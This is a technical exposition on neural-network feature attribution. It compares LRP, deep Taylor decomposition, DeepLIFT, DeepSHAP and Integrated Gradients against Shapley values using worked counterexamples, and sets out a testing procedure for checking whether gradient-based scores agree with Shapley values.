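A deep network has many kinks, which is why the gradient was erratic in the barbell video. Samek and colleagues describe LRP-γ as a smoothed version of the chain rule that needs only one backward pass. The smoothing makes the scores steadier, but it doesn't bring them much closer to the Shapley values here. At $(1.01, 1)$, each LRP-γ score is smaller than the Shapley value by about 0.5, and each gradient × input score is larger by about the same amount.

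### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory behind these rules does not justify their scores. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the expansion point is in the same linear piece as the input. Sixt and Landgraf first prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region, and that a valid root point for a hidden layer must still lie within the linear piece of the network above it. These pieces can be tiny, since their number can grow exponentially with depth.

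The bias example shows why a root outside the input's linear piece is no use. Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative so that the origin is always a root. The function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ does have a root at the origin, but its gradient is also zero there, so expanding at the origin gives both features a score of zero.

To test how often this happens, Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for a small three-layer network with ten input units and random weights. They tried LRP-0, LRP-γ with $\gamma = 1$, and the $w^2$- and $z^+$-rules on 1,000 random inputs. Every rule produced some root points outside the input's linear piece. Some root points had the same network output as the original input, so they could not explain where that output came from. Although the network was untrained, these results are a counterexample to the claim that the rules always choose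 valid root points.

The second point is that valid root points still leave the scores undetermined. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, every root point on the kink has the form $(s,s)$ and gives the scores

$$(2 - s,\; s - 1)$$

at $(2,1)$. Any two numbers that sum to 1 are the scores for some $s$. With $s = 100$, feature 1 gets −98 and feature 2 gets 99. Requiring the inputs to be non-negative doesn't exclude this root.

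DTD leaves more freedom in deeper networks. Suppose $x_1$ is the output of a hidden neuron with relevance $R_1 = x_1 - s$. An exact Taylor expansion one layer down needs the derivative of $R_1$ with respect to $x_1$. If $s$ is constant near the input, the derivative is 1, the same as the gradient of $f$. If $s$ varies with the input, the derivative is $1 - \partial s/\partial x_1$, which can be any number because DTD doesn't restrict how the root point varies.

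Sixt and Landgraf prove that, for whole networks, DTD with locally constant root points reduces to the gradient multiplied by $x - \tilde x$, so it has no advantage over gradient × input. They also prove that if the root points vary with the input, DTD can be used to justify any explanation. They contrast this with the Shapley value, whose axioms single out one answer. The contrast is slightly too favorable to the Shapley value, since the axioms apply only after the analyst has chosen a value function. But an analyst can state a single baseline in one line, whereas DTD uses a different root point for every neuron, and most users never see them.

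Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the linear pieces, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each layer would then add another order of derivatives to the calculation.

### Explanations that ignore the class

Sixt and Landgraf wanted to explain a practical failure that Sixt and other colleagues had reported in 2020. With the $z^+$-rule, heatmaps (scores drawn as an image) hardly changed when the researchers randomised a network's last layer.

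The cause is repeated averaging. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. After five layers, relevance that started at the first neuron is split 50.02% to 49.98%, and relevance that started at the second is split 49.98% to 50.02%. The heatmap therefore barely depends on which neuron the relevance came from. Negative messages can prevent this convergence, but the $z^+$-rule never produces any.

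Arras and colleagues (2022) doubted that the problem matters for ordinary networks. They had found that the $z^+$-rule highlighted the right objects in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the correct one left the heatmap visually unchanged.

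The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so information about the question can reach the heatmap even if those layers don't affect the heatmap. A heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network answered "sphere" and not "cube". The Shapley values for two answers would differ whenever features affect the two outputs differently.

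Using LRP-0 in the top layers reduces the problem. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) combined it with the $z^+$-rule in the convolutional layers and found that the heatmaps changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the pattern within the convolutional layers remains nearly fixed. If the last convolutional layer is an 8 × 8 grid, changing the class can only strengthen or weaken each cell's part of the heatmap.

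### The case for the rules

Samek, Arras and colleagues had already defended the rules, in a chapter that Sixt and Landgraf cite, by expanding each neuron's relevance model. A single neuron is exactly linear wherever it is active, so the expansion has no higher-order terms and a root point is easy to find. The root point doesn't need to lie in the same linear piece of the whole network for this expansion.

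The argument then depends on the relevance model, particularly on treating $c_k$ as constant. This is exact for the output neuron, where $c_k = 1$. For lower layers, Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that LRP always gives a neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a factor. That factor depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which weaken the effect of any one activation.

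The argument is plausible for wide layers but can fail badly in small ones. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the relevance of feature 1 at $(2,1)$ is 1.5. In the relevance model, this is $0.75\,x_1$, which has a slope of 0.75, but differentiating the LRP-γ formula gives 1.125. A wide layer reduces the effect of changing one activation, but moving to a root point can change many activations at once. Sixt and Landgraf also object that $c_k$ can't be constant across the whole input space, and that nothing keeps the root points in a region where it is even approximately constant.

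Samek, Arras and colleagues also prefer root points close to the actual activations, because a distant reference such as the origin brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. They also want root points to be inputs that the layer could actually receive. For these reasons, they reserve LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers, and recommend LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output. For the convolutional layers below, they prefer rules that favour positive contributions, because each pixel's positive and negative effects are hard to separate there.

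The root point can't always be an input that the layer could receive. Sixt and Landgraf state that LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ all use non-negative root points, but a positive bias can make this impossible. The neuron $\max(0, x_1 + 1)$ reaches its kink only at $x_1 = -1$, which no ReLU layer can output. Closeness to the input doesn't determine which root to use either. In the example at $(2,1)$, the nearest root gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the root that reproduces the Shapley values is more than twice as far away. Sixt and Landgraf also quote the 2019 chapter by Montavon, Binder and colleagues as advising users to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable. This may be sensible advice for designing a display, but an explanation can be understandable without describing the model correctly.

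The objection therefore weakens the claim that Taylor's theorem guarantees the scores, but it doesn't show that every LRP heatmap is misleading. LRP users should report the rule for each layer and, for a classifier, check that the heatmap changes with the class being explained.

The connection to the Shapley value is closer for single neurons. Suppose a rule sends no negative messages, as with the $z^+$- and $w^2$-rules, and its root point lies on the neuron's kink. Switching any set of inputs from the root point to their actual values then never turns the neuron off, so its output is affine across all the mixed inputs. The messages are therefore exactly the Shapley values of the relevance model, with the root point as the baseline. For the $w^2$-rule at $(2,1)$, the messages and the Shapley values are both $(0.5, 0.5)$. The match doesn't extend to the whole network, because each neuron has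 its own baseline.

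## Passing Shapley values backward through a network

We can run the baseline input $b$ through the network once, record every neuron's activation, and measure all changes from those values, so we don't have to choose a baseline for each neuron separately. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method based on this idea.

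Let $\Delta y$ be the difference between a neuron's activation on $x$ and its activation on $b$. DeepLIFT divides $\Delta y$ among the neuron's inputs, then divides each input's share by that input's own change to get a multiplier $m$. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do:

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}.$$

One backward pass is therefore enough. If the shares are complete in every layer, the final scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.

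### Rescale and RevealCancel

DeepLIFT has two rules for activation functions. Under both, each input to a neuron's weighted sum $h$ contributes its weight times its change from the baseline. The Rescale rule gives the activation function $y = g(h)$ the multiplier $\Delta y/\Delta h$. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2,1)$ with an all-zero baseline, the weighted sum and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are $(2,-1)$.

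In a bias-free ReLU network with an all-zero baseline, this multiplier is 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, the same as the ReLU's slope. Rescale therefore gives the same scores in this case as gradient × input, LRP-0 and IG.

Rescale and the gradient can differ when a neuron has a bias. Consider $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with an all-zero baseline. The output is 1 if either feature is 1, so the gradient and leave-one-out occlusion both give zero. From the baseline to the input, the neuron's weighted sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore 1/2, and Rescale gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, which matches the Shapley values.

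For a single neuron, Rescale equals IG because $\Delta y/\Delta h$ is the average slope of $g$ along the straight line. Rescale therefore differs from the Shapley value wherever IG does. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2,1)$, Rescale and IG both give $(4/3, 2/3)$, while the Shapley values are $(3/2, 1/2)$.

The RevealCancel rule adds up the positive terms of the weighted sum into $\Delta^+$ and the negative terms into $\Delta^-$, and treats these totals as two players. With $h_0$ as the weighted sum on the baseline, the positive player gets

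$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta^+) - g(h_0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(h_0 + \Delta^+ + \Delta^-) - g(h_0 + \Delta^-)\bigr].$$

Swapping the signs gives $\Delta y^-$. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, $\Delta^+ = 2$ and $\Delta^- = -1$. The positive player adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so it gets 1.5. The negative player adds 0 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, so it gets −0.5. Each player contains only one feature, so 1.5 and −0.5 are the exact Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

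With several features on one side, the rule divides that side's total in proportion to their terms. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, call this a $k$-partition approximation: split a neuron's inputs into $k$ sets, compute exact Shapley values for the sets, and divide each set's value proportionally. Rescale uses one set and RevealCancel uses two. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ at $(2,1,2)$, a third set gives every feature its own player:

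| Number of sets | Rule | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rescale | (2, 1, −2) |
| 2 | RevealCancel | (1.33, 0.67, −1) |
| 3 | Exact Shapley value | (1.33, 0.83, −1.17) |

The computation grows exponentially with the number of sets, so the exact version is impractical for a neuron with hundreds of inputs.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase so that one digit would turn into another. Across 1,000 images, RevealCancel changed the log odds more than the other backward methods, and using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. IG did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that flat regions of the network had little effect on this task.

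In a second test, a network had to detect whether a simulated DNA sequence contained both of two motifs (short functional patterns). Gradient × input, IG and Rescale sometimes missed one of the motifs, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. But in the convolutional layers, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results with Rescale. They reasoned that a neuron that does not fire may have received only noise, so it should pass nothing back.

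This is a reasonable preference, but it moves the scores away from the Shapley value. At $(1,2)$, $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ is 0 and Rescale gives $(0,0)$, while RevealCancel gives the Shapley value, $(0.5, -0.5)$.

### Why a chain rule fails for Shapley values

Computing exact Shapley values within every layer and passing them backward does not always give the Shapley values of the whole network. Suppose a network computes $x_1^2x_2$ as $(x_1 \cdot x_2) \cdot x_1$, with input $(1,1)$ and an all-zero baseline. The outer multiplication splits the output of 1 equally between $x_1$ and the product $p = x_1x_2$. The inner multiplication then splits the 1/2 assigned to $p$ equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The resulting scores are $(3/4, 1/4)$, but the Shapley values of the whole network are $(1/2, 1/2)$, because the output is 0 if either feature is set to its baseline.

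The network can also compute the same function as $(x_1 \cdot x_1) \cdot x_2$. The outer multiplication then gives 1/2 to $x_2$ and 1/2 to the square, which passes its whole share to $x_1$. The scores are $(1/2, 1/2)$, which happen to equal the Shapley values. IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ for either version.

The error in $(x_1 \cdot x_2) \cdot x_1$ arises because the outer multiplication treats $p$ and $x_1$ as separate players. It includes the case where $p$ is present and $x_1$ is missing, but $p$ is zero whenever $x_1$ is missing. The error grows if the network keeps multiplying by $x_1$, since each multiplication halves feature 2's share. For $x_1^{10}x_2$, that share is 1/1024, compared with 1/11 under IG and 1/2 under the Shapley value.

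Passing Shapley values backward can give scores that differ from the Shapley values of the whole function even when no feature is repeated. For the product $(x_1 \cdot x_2) \cdot x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the backward pass gives the scores $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The scores differ because features 1 and 2 enter the outer multiplication as a single player, just as they would if they were merged into a group.

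ReLU networks have the same problem. A single neuron can compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$, and for non-negative inputs, two neurons can compute the same function as $\max(0, \max(0, x_1 - x_2) - x_3)$. At $(3,1,1)$, the inner neuron outputs 2, with Shapley values of 2.5 for feature 1 and −0.5 for feature 2. The outer neuron's Shapley values are 1.5 for the inner neuron and −0.5 for feature 3. Passing the 1.5 down to features 1 and 2 multiplies their scores by $1.5/2$.

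| Function and input | How the network computes it | Layer-wise scores | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) | $(x_1 \cdot x_2) \cdot x_1$ | (3/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) | $(x_1 \cdot x_1) \cdot x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) | $(x_1 \cdot x_2) \cdot x_3$ | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ at (3, 1, 1) | one neuron | (2, −0.5, −0.5) | (2, −0.5, −0.5) |
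| $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ at (3, 1, 1) | two neurons | (1.875, −0.375, −0.5) | (2, −0.5, −0.5) |

The two-neuron version goes wrong here because the outer neuron's calculation uses only two values of the inner neuron, 0 and 2, but the inner neuron outputs 3 when feature 2 is missing.

The chain rule works for derivatives because every smooth layer is linear over an infinitesimal change. Over a finite change, a multiplier is the slope of a line between two points, and the layer may be far from that line at the mixed inputs.

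These errors can occur only when one nonlinear step follows another. If everything above a layer is affine, exact scores for that layer's neurons add up to exact scores for the network, by the linearity axiom. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has one nonlinear neuron and a linear output. At $(2,1)$, RevealCancel gives $(2 - 1.5,\; 0.5) = (0.5,\; 0.5)$, which is the Shapley value. Rescale gives $(0,1)$.

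A method is implementation invariant if two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. The Shapley value and IG have this property because they use only the function's values or derivatives. Layer-wise methods, including Rescale, generally lack it. For $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $(3,1)$, Rescale gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ if a single neuron does the calculation, but $(2, -1)$ if another neuron computes $\max(0, x_1 - 1)$ first. An engineer could therefore change an explanation by rewriting code without changing any prediction.

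### DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT uses rules chosen by intuition. Lundberg and Lee proposed replacing them with the Shapley values of each component of the network, and called the result Deep SHAP. Fast formulas exist for weighted sums, activation functions with one input, and max pooling. The main improvement is in max pooling, where DeepLIFT passed scores back using plain gradients. Lundberg and Lee found an algorithm that computes Shapley values for the max function with $M$ inputs in about $M^2$ steps instead of $2^M$.

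Their last equation, which multiplies the combined multiplier by the feature's change, uses an "approximately equal" sign. They also tested whether scores closer to the Shapley value are better at finding the pixels that turn an 8 into a 3. The newer DeepLIFT rules did better than the older ones, but the test covered 20 images and did not include Deep SHAP.

Chen and colleagues extended the method to a series of different models, $h_k \circ \dots \circ h_1$, in which each model's output is an input to the next. The combined output of the first $i$ models is written $f_i$. The method computes scores for the inputs to the last model, divides each score by the change in the corresponding entry of $f_{k-1}$, and multiplies the result by the scores that the previous model assigns to its inputs. The scores within each model come from TreeSHAP for trees, Rescale for neural networks, and an exact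 formula for linear models. When there are many baselines, the method averages the scores over them, whereas the 2017 version used the mean input as its only baseline.

Chen and colleagues prove that the scores sum to the correct total at every stage if the method used for each model is complete. They also state that the scores are exact interventional Shapley values if every model in the series is linear. They claim only that the scores approximate these values for nonlinear models, and they warn that the method may violate implementation invariance.

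One example is a bank whose loan model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. The bank can compute attributions for its model's inputs and send each company the attribution for that company's score, which the company then divides among its own features. Nobody has to share a model, but everyone must use the same baselines.

Dividing by the change in an intermediate value can hide important features. Suppose an applicant's high income and late payments cancel out, so that the credit score equals the baseline's. The method replaces the division by zero with zero, so both features get zero attribution. If the bank's model favours higher credit scores, however, the Shapley values for the whole series would be positive for income and negative for late payments.

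Three experiments measured speed and the quality of the rankings:

- **Digits.** A neural network extracted features from images, and a tree ensemble used them to recognise zeros. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than methods that only query the model. When the researchers masked the top 10% of pixels, it did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as permutation sampling.
- **Mortality.** Chen and colleagues treated the loss, a measure of prediction error, as a final function in the series. DeepSHAP explained it about a hundred times faster than the query-only methods.
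- **Loans.** On a simulated series of fraud, credit and bank models with 22 features, DeepSHAP's top five features were competitive with those from KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, and it was several orders of magnitude faster.

These tests measure the quality of a ranking, not the distance from exact Shapley values, so they cannot show how large the layer-wise error is. Chen and colleagues recommend DeepSHAP for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer running an axiomatic method to completion or using an interpretable model, where feasible.

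*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimators. Drawing more background examples reduces sampling noise but not the layer-wise error. The review reports that Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which passes uncertainty about the activations through the network, had lower bias than DeepLIFT in one study. However, it supports fewer types of layer.

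### Two claims of exactness

Sarpong and Commey write that DeepSHAP is exact for compositions of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline. The single neuron $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ is a counterexample. DeepSHAP treats the weighted sum and the ReLU as separate components, so it reduces to Rescale and gives $(2,-1)$ instead of $(1.5,-0.5)$. Computing exact Shapley values for whole neurons would fix this example but not the two-neuron version of $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$. The claim holds if no neuron switches on or off between the mixed inputs.

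*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* lists the same formula for DeepSHAP as for the Shapley value, with a share of $1/|S|$ for each member of an interaction. The theorem behind that entry treats one neuron as the output and the layer below as the features. Under those conditions, the result follows almost directly from the definition, since the paper assumes exact Shapley values inside each layer. The summary table omits these conditions, so a reader could easily conclude that the two methods agree on a whole network. The split of $(3/4, 1/4)$ for $x_1^2x_2$ shows that they can differ. The paper's experiments left out the backward methods, so they could not have revealed the difference.

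### Products in attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of value vectors from the tokens it attends to. The layer computes the weights by comparing the token's query vector with the other tokens' key vectors, then applying a softmax so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the layer multiplies activations together.

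With a zero baseline, the Shapley value splits a product $av$ equally between its two factors, as it does for $x_1x_2$, because neither factor adds anything without the other. The midpoint gradient gives the same split. With $N$ factors, the Shapley value gives each factor $1/N$ of the product.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends LRP to transformers and uses this equal split. Gradient × input gives each factor twice as much, so halving the gradient at every product is a simple way to implement the split.

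The choice of zero for both factors matters. If $a_0$ and $v_0$ are the factors' values on a baseline input, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12 (a - a_0)(v + v_0), \qquad \phi_v = \tfrac12 (v - v_0)(a + a_0).$$

Suppose the attention weight is 0.5 on both the input and the baseline, while the value rises from 0 to 1. The product rises from 0 to 0.5 entirely because of the value, so the Shapley scores are 0 for the weight and 0.5 for the value. The equal split gives 0.25 to each. Softmax never outputs exactly zero for a token that it includes, so no baseline input produces a zero attention weight. This is why the equal split is a Shapley value for the multiplication by itself, but generally not for a comparison between two inputs to the network.

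The order of multiplication also affects the scores in practice. Linear attention omits the softmax, so its output for one query is a query times a key times a value. If $x_2$ supplies the query and $x_1$ supplies both the key and the value, the output is $x_1^2x_2$. Multiplying the query by the key first gives the attended token $x_1$ a score of 3/4. Multiplying the key by the value first, which saves computation on long texts, gives it a score of 1/2, although the prediction is the same apart from rounding.

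Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned which layers need rules and how to apply them. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes an identity rule for activation functions, which passes relevance through unchanged. This is consistent with the Shapley value of that step, since its only input must get all the credit. The paper notes that early LRP code for transformers applied rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward networks between them.

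*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes attributing relevance to a token's position as well as to the token itself. In Shapley terms, this adds players to the game, so a token's score could change even if the model and text stay the same.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) instead compares LRP with leave-one-out. The two methods disagree even on a single product with an all-zero baseline, where leave-one-out gives each factor $av$ and LRP with the equal split gives each $av/2$.

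*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies such rules outside language, to a forecasting model. It multiplies each input by a gradient computed in one backward pass with modified rules for nonlinearities, attention and normalisation. It then averages the absolute values of these scores over many examples and uses the result in place of the average squared gradient. The two averages can rank features differently. In $f = x_1 + x_2$, both gradients are 1, so the average squared gradients are equal, but if $x_1$ is typically ten times as large as $x_2$, its average score is ten times as large too.

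*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which applies a relevance rule to each operation instead of each layer. It follows the graph of operations that automatic differentiation software records during the forward pass, so it doesn't need special code for each architecture. But when a rule depends on how the network groups its operations, as the equal split does, the scores depend on the graph that the software happened to record.

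## Testing whether a gradient-based score can replace the Shapley value

A trained network doesn't come with a short formula whose exponents one can inspect, so the exact conditions for agreement are hard to verify directly. It is easier to test the scores on inputs like those the analyst wants to explain. The procedure below starts with checks that need only a few runs of the model:

1. Fix the features, the baseline, the value function and the output, and use them for both methods.
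2. Check that the gradient-based scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$.
3. Compare the gradients at the baseline, the midpoint and the input.
4. Measure what each feature adds on its own and what the model loses without it.
5. Estimate Shapley values, with standard errors, on a random sample of inputs.
6. Report how often the signs agree, the rank correlation and the total absolute difference.

A failed check is often enough to reject a score. Passing the first four is never enough to accept one.

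### Making the comparison fair

Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order for investigating a disagreement between two methods. They first confirm that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then compare value functions and baselines, and then measure each method's numerical error against a longer run. They count only a gap that remains after these checks as a real disagreement. They point out that many reported disagreements, such as those between plain gradients and KernelSHAP, don't meet this standard because the two methods compute different quantities.

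The reference values for the test have to come from a method that converges to the Shapley value, such as enumeration, permutation sampling or KernelSHAP. GradientSHAP is unsuitable, despite its name. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) describes it as expected gradients with random noise added to the input. More samples therefore bring its result closer to an average of IG scores, which may be far from the Shapley value.

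### What the sum and the gradients can reveal

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compares methods on the function $f = x_1 + x_1x_2^2$. With an all-zero baseline and $x = (1,1)$, the total to explain is 2.

| Method | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (2, 2) | 4 |
| IG | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| Shapley value | (3/2, 1/2) | 2 |

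Checking the sum of the scores rules out gradient × input, but it can't distinguish IG from the Shapley value. For a method that is complete by design, this check only tests the implementation, for example whether IG used enough steps.

Comparing the gradients at $b$ and $x$ helps test scores that use a single gradient. If the gradient for a feature differs between the two points, its two end-point scores differ too, so at most one of them can equal its Shapley value. This difference doesn't rule out IG, which gives the exact Shapley values for $x_1x_2$ even though the gradient changes all along the line.

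Equal gradients prove less than one might hope. The gradient can be constant along the whole line from $b$ to $x$ while the methods disagree, as with $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. It can happen with smooth functions too. Let

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

again with $x = (1,1)$ and an all-zero baseline. The last term and its derivatives vanish wherever $x_1 = x_2$, so the gradient is $(1,1)$ at every point on the line. Gradient × input and IG both give $(1,1)$, which sums to the correct total of 2. But the output is 5 with feature 1 alone and 1 with feature 2 alone, so the Shapley values are $(3,-1)$. Even the sign of feature 2's score is different.

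### Insertion and leave-one-out effects

Finding such cases requires running the model on mixed inputs. The insertion effect of feature $i$ is $v(\{i\})$, and its leave-one-out effect is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Measuring both for every feature takes $2n + 2$ evaluations, or 42 for 20 features. With 100 background examples instead of a single baseline, the total is 4,101, because the unchanged input still needs only one evaluation while each of the other 41 needs 100.

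For the last function, the insertion effects are $(5,1)$ and the leave-one-out effects are $(1,-3)$. They differ because of an interaction that the gradients along the line did not show.

In terms of interaction dividends, the insertion effect is $I(\{i\})$ and the leave-one-out effect is the sum of every dividend that includes $i$. If no interaction involves more than two features, their average is therefore exactly the Shapley value, and one can compare the gradient score with it directly. The averages also provide a check on that assumption. Adding them up over all features gives

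$$v(N) + \sum_{|T| \ge 3} \left(\frac{|T|}{2} - 1\right) I(T),$$

so a sum other than $v(N)$ proves that some interaction involves three or more features. In the study-room model, the averages are 4 for the book and 1 each for the desk and the lamp. They sum to 6 instead of 5 because of the three-way interaction.

If each of two features has an insertion effect equal to its leave-one-out effect, the pair has no interaction dividend, and each feature's Shapley value is its insertion effect. The gradient score can still be wrong, as with the fertiliser curve, where both effects are 9.93 but gradient × input is 0.34. The test should therefore also compare the gradient score with the two effects.

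With more features, interactions can cancel. Consider

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 3(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3) - 6x_1x_2x_3$$

at $(1,1,1)$ with an all-zero baseline. Every insertion and leave-one-out effect is 1, but the total is 6 and each Shapley value is 2. Here the sum gives the problem away. With three features, moreover, the $2n+2$ evaluations cover all eight coalitions, so one can compute the Shapley values directly.

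From four features on, some coalitions remain unseen, and the cancellation can be complete. Let

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 6(x_1x_2 - x_3x_4 + x_1x_3x_4 + x_2x_3x_4 - x_1x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_4),$$

with every feature equal to 1 and an all-zero baseline.

| Quantity | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Sum over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion effect | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
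| Gradient at $b$, times $d$ | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
| Gradient at $x$, times $d$ | 1 each | 1 each | 4 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, times $d$ | 2.5 each | −0.5 each | 4 |
| IG and Shapley value | 2 each | 0 each | 4 |

Without the midpoint gradient, an analyst would probably conclude that this model is linear and accept gradient × input, which assigns nonzero scores to two features whose Shapley values are zero. This makes the midpoint worth including, though it requires computing one more gradient. But for 20 features, the checks still cover only 42 of about a million coalitions, and a model can behave differently on any of the others.

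### Estimating Shapley values on a sample

The next step is to compare the score with Shapley estimates. The test inputs should resemble those that people will want explained. If a lender explains only rejections, a test on all applicants could miss a problem that mainly affects the rejected ones.

The analyst should also decide in advance what counts as a failure. A lender that reports three reasons for each refusal might count a failure whenever the two methods give different top three reasons. If none of 100 randomly chosen inputs fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 inputs without a failure.

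Three measures of agreement are useful together:

- **Sign agreement** is the share of features whose scores have the same sign under both methods.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the features and ignores the size of the scores.
- **Total absolute difference** is $\sum_i |g_i - \phi_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient-based score.

For the polynomial $3x_1 + 2x_1x_2 + x_1^2x_2$, gradient × input gave $(11,6)$ and the Shapley values were $(6,3)$. The signs agree and the rank correlation is 1, but the absolute differences between the two sets of scores add up to 8, when the prediction itself is 9.

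Rank correlation and sign agreement can also be low when the two methods give nearly the same scores. Suppose a model has 100 features, both methods give the same large positive scores to five of them, and the other 95 scores are tiny and in unrelated orders. The expected rank correlation is then only about 0.14. If the signs of the tiny scores are also random, the expected sign agreement is 52.5%. The total absolute difference, which is close to zero, is a much better measure of agreement here.

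Sampling error inflates the total absolute difference, because errors of either sign increase it. If the gradient-based scores equaled the Shapley values, and the estimates for 50 features had a standard error of 0.01 each, the measured difference would still average about 0.4, which is large if the prediction being explained is 1. Two independent Shapley runs of the same length would differ by about 0.56 on average, so it makes sense to report that figure alongside the comparison. For sign agreement, one can leave out features whose Shapley estimates are within a few standard errors of zero.

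### Published comparisons

Published results rarely show whether a gradient-based score can replace the Shapley value for a particular model, and some measure something other than their labels suggest. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, with few active at once. They took the features from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and trained two small classifiers on them to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive.

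For the linear classifier, SHAP, IG and gradient × input gave identical scores, as follows from the algebra. The other classifier had 116 input features and one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons. Its rank correlations between pairs of methods, based on absolute scores, ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. IG and gradient × input agreed strongly with each other but only moderately with SHAP.

"SHAP" here means the software's DeepExplainer, which implements DeepSHAP, so this result does not show a gap between IG and the Shapley value. With one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepSHAP gives the same scores as IG for any given baseline, because the Rescale rule equals IG on each neuron and the output layer only adds the neurons up. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the SHAP scores over 100 background sentences but computed IG against the mean of those sentences. The difference between the two must therefore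 come from the baselines, apart from numerical error in the 50-step integral. They could have estimated the Shapley values by sampling permutations and used those as the reference, since 400 permutations of 116 features take about 46,000 evaluations of a very small network for each sentence and baseline.

Agreement also tends to look better after scores are averaged. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compares DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP on a neural network for time-series recordings. The rank correlation between the two methods was weak within most channels but very strong when whole channels were ranked by overall relevance. For example, if one method gives a channel scores of 2 and 0 at two moments and the other gives 0 and 2, both give it an average of 1. The methods could therefore be interchangeable for identifying which channels the model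 uses, but not for explaining what happened at a particular moment.

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compares whole models. It ranks three language models by how plausible their explanations are, and the ranking is the same with IG as with SHAP, although the scores differ in scale and in how much they vary between subgroups. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The paper supports its finding with a lemma that increasing transformations preserve rankings, but it acknowledges that IG and SHAP need not be related by such a transformation.

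Sarpong and Commey cite the low median rank correlation from a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, which included methods that define a missing feature differently. The correlation shows how much an explanation can depend on an analyst's choice of tool, but it doesn't measure how far IG is from the Shapley value when their baselines match.

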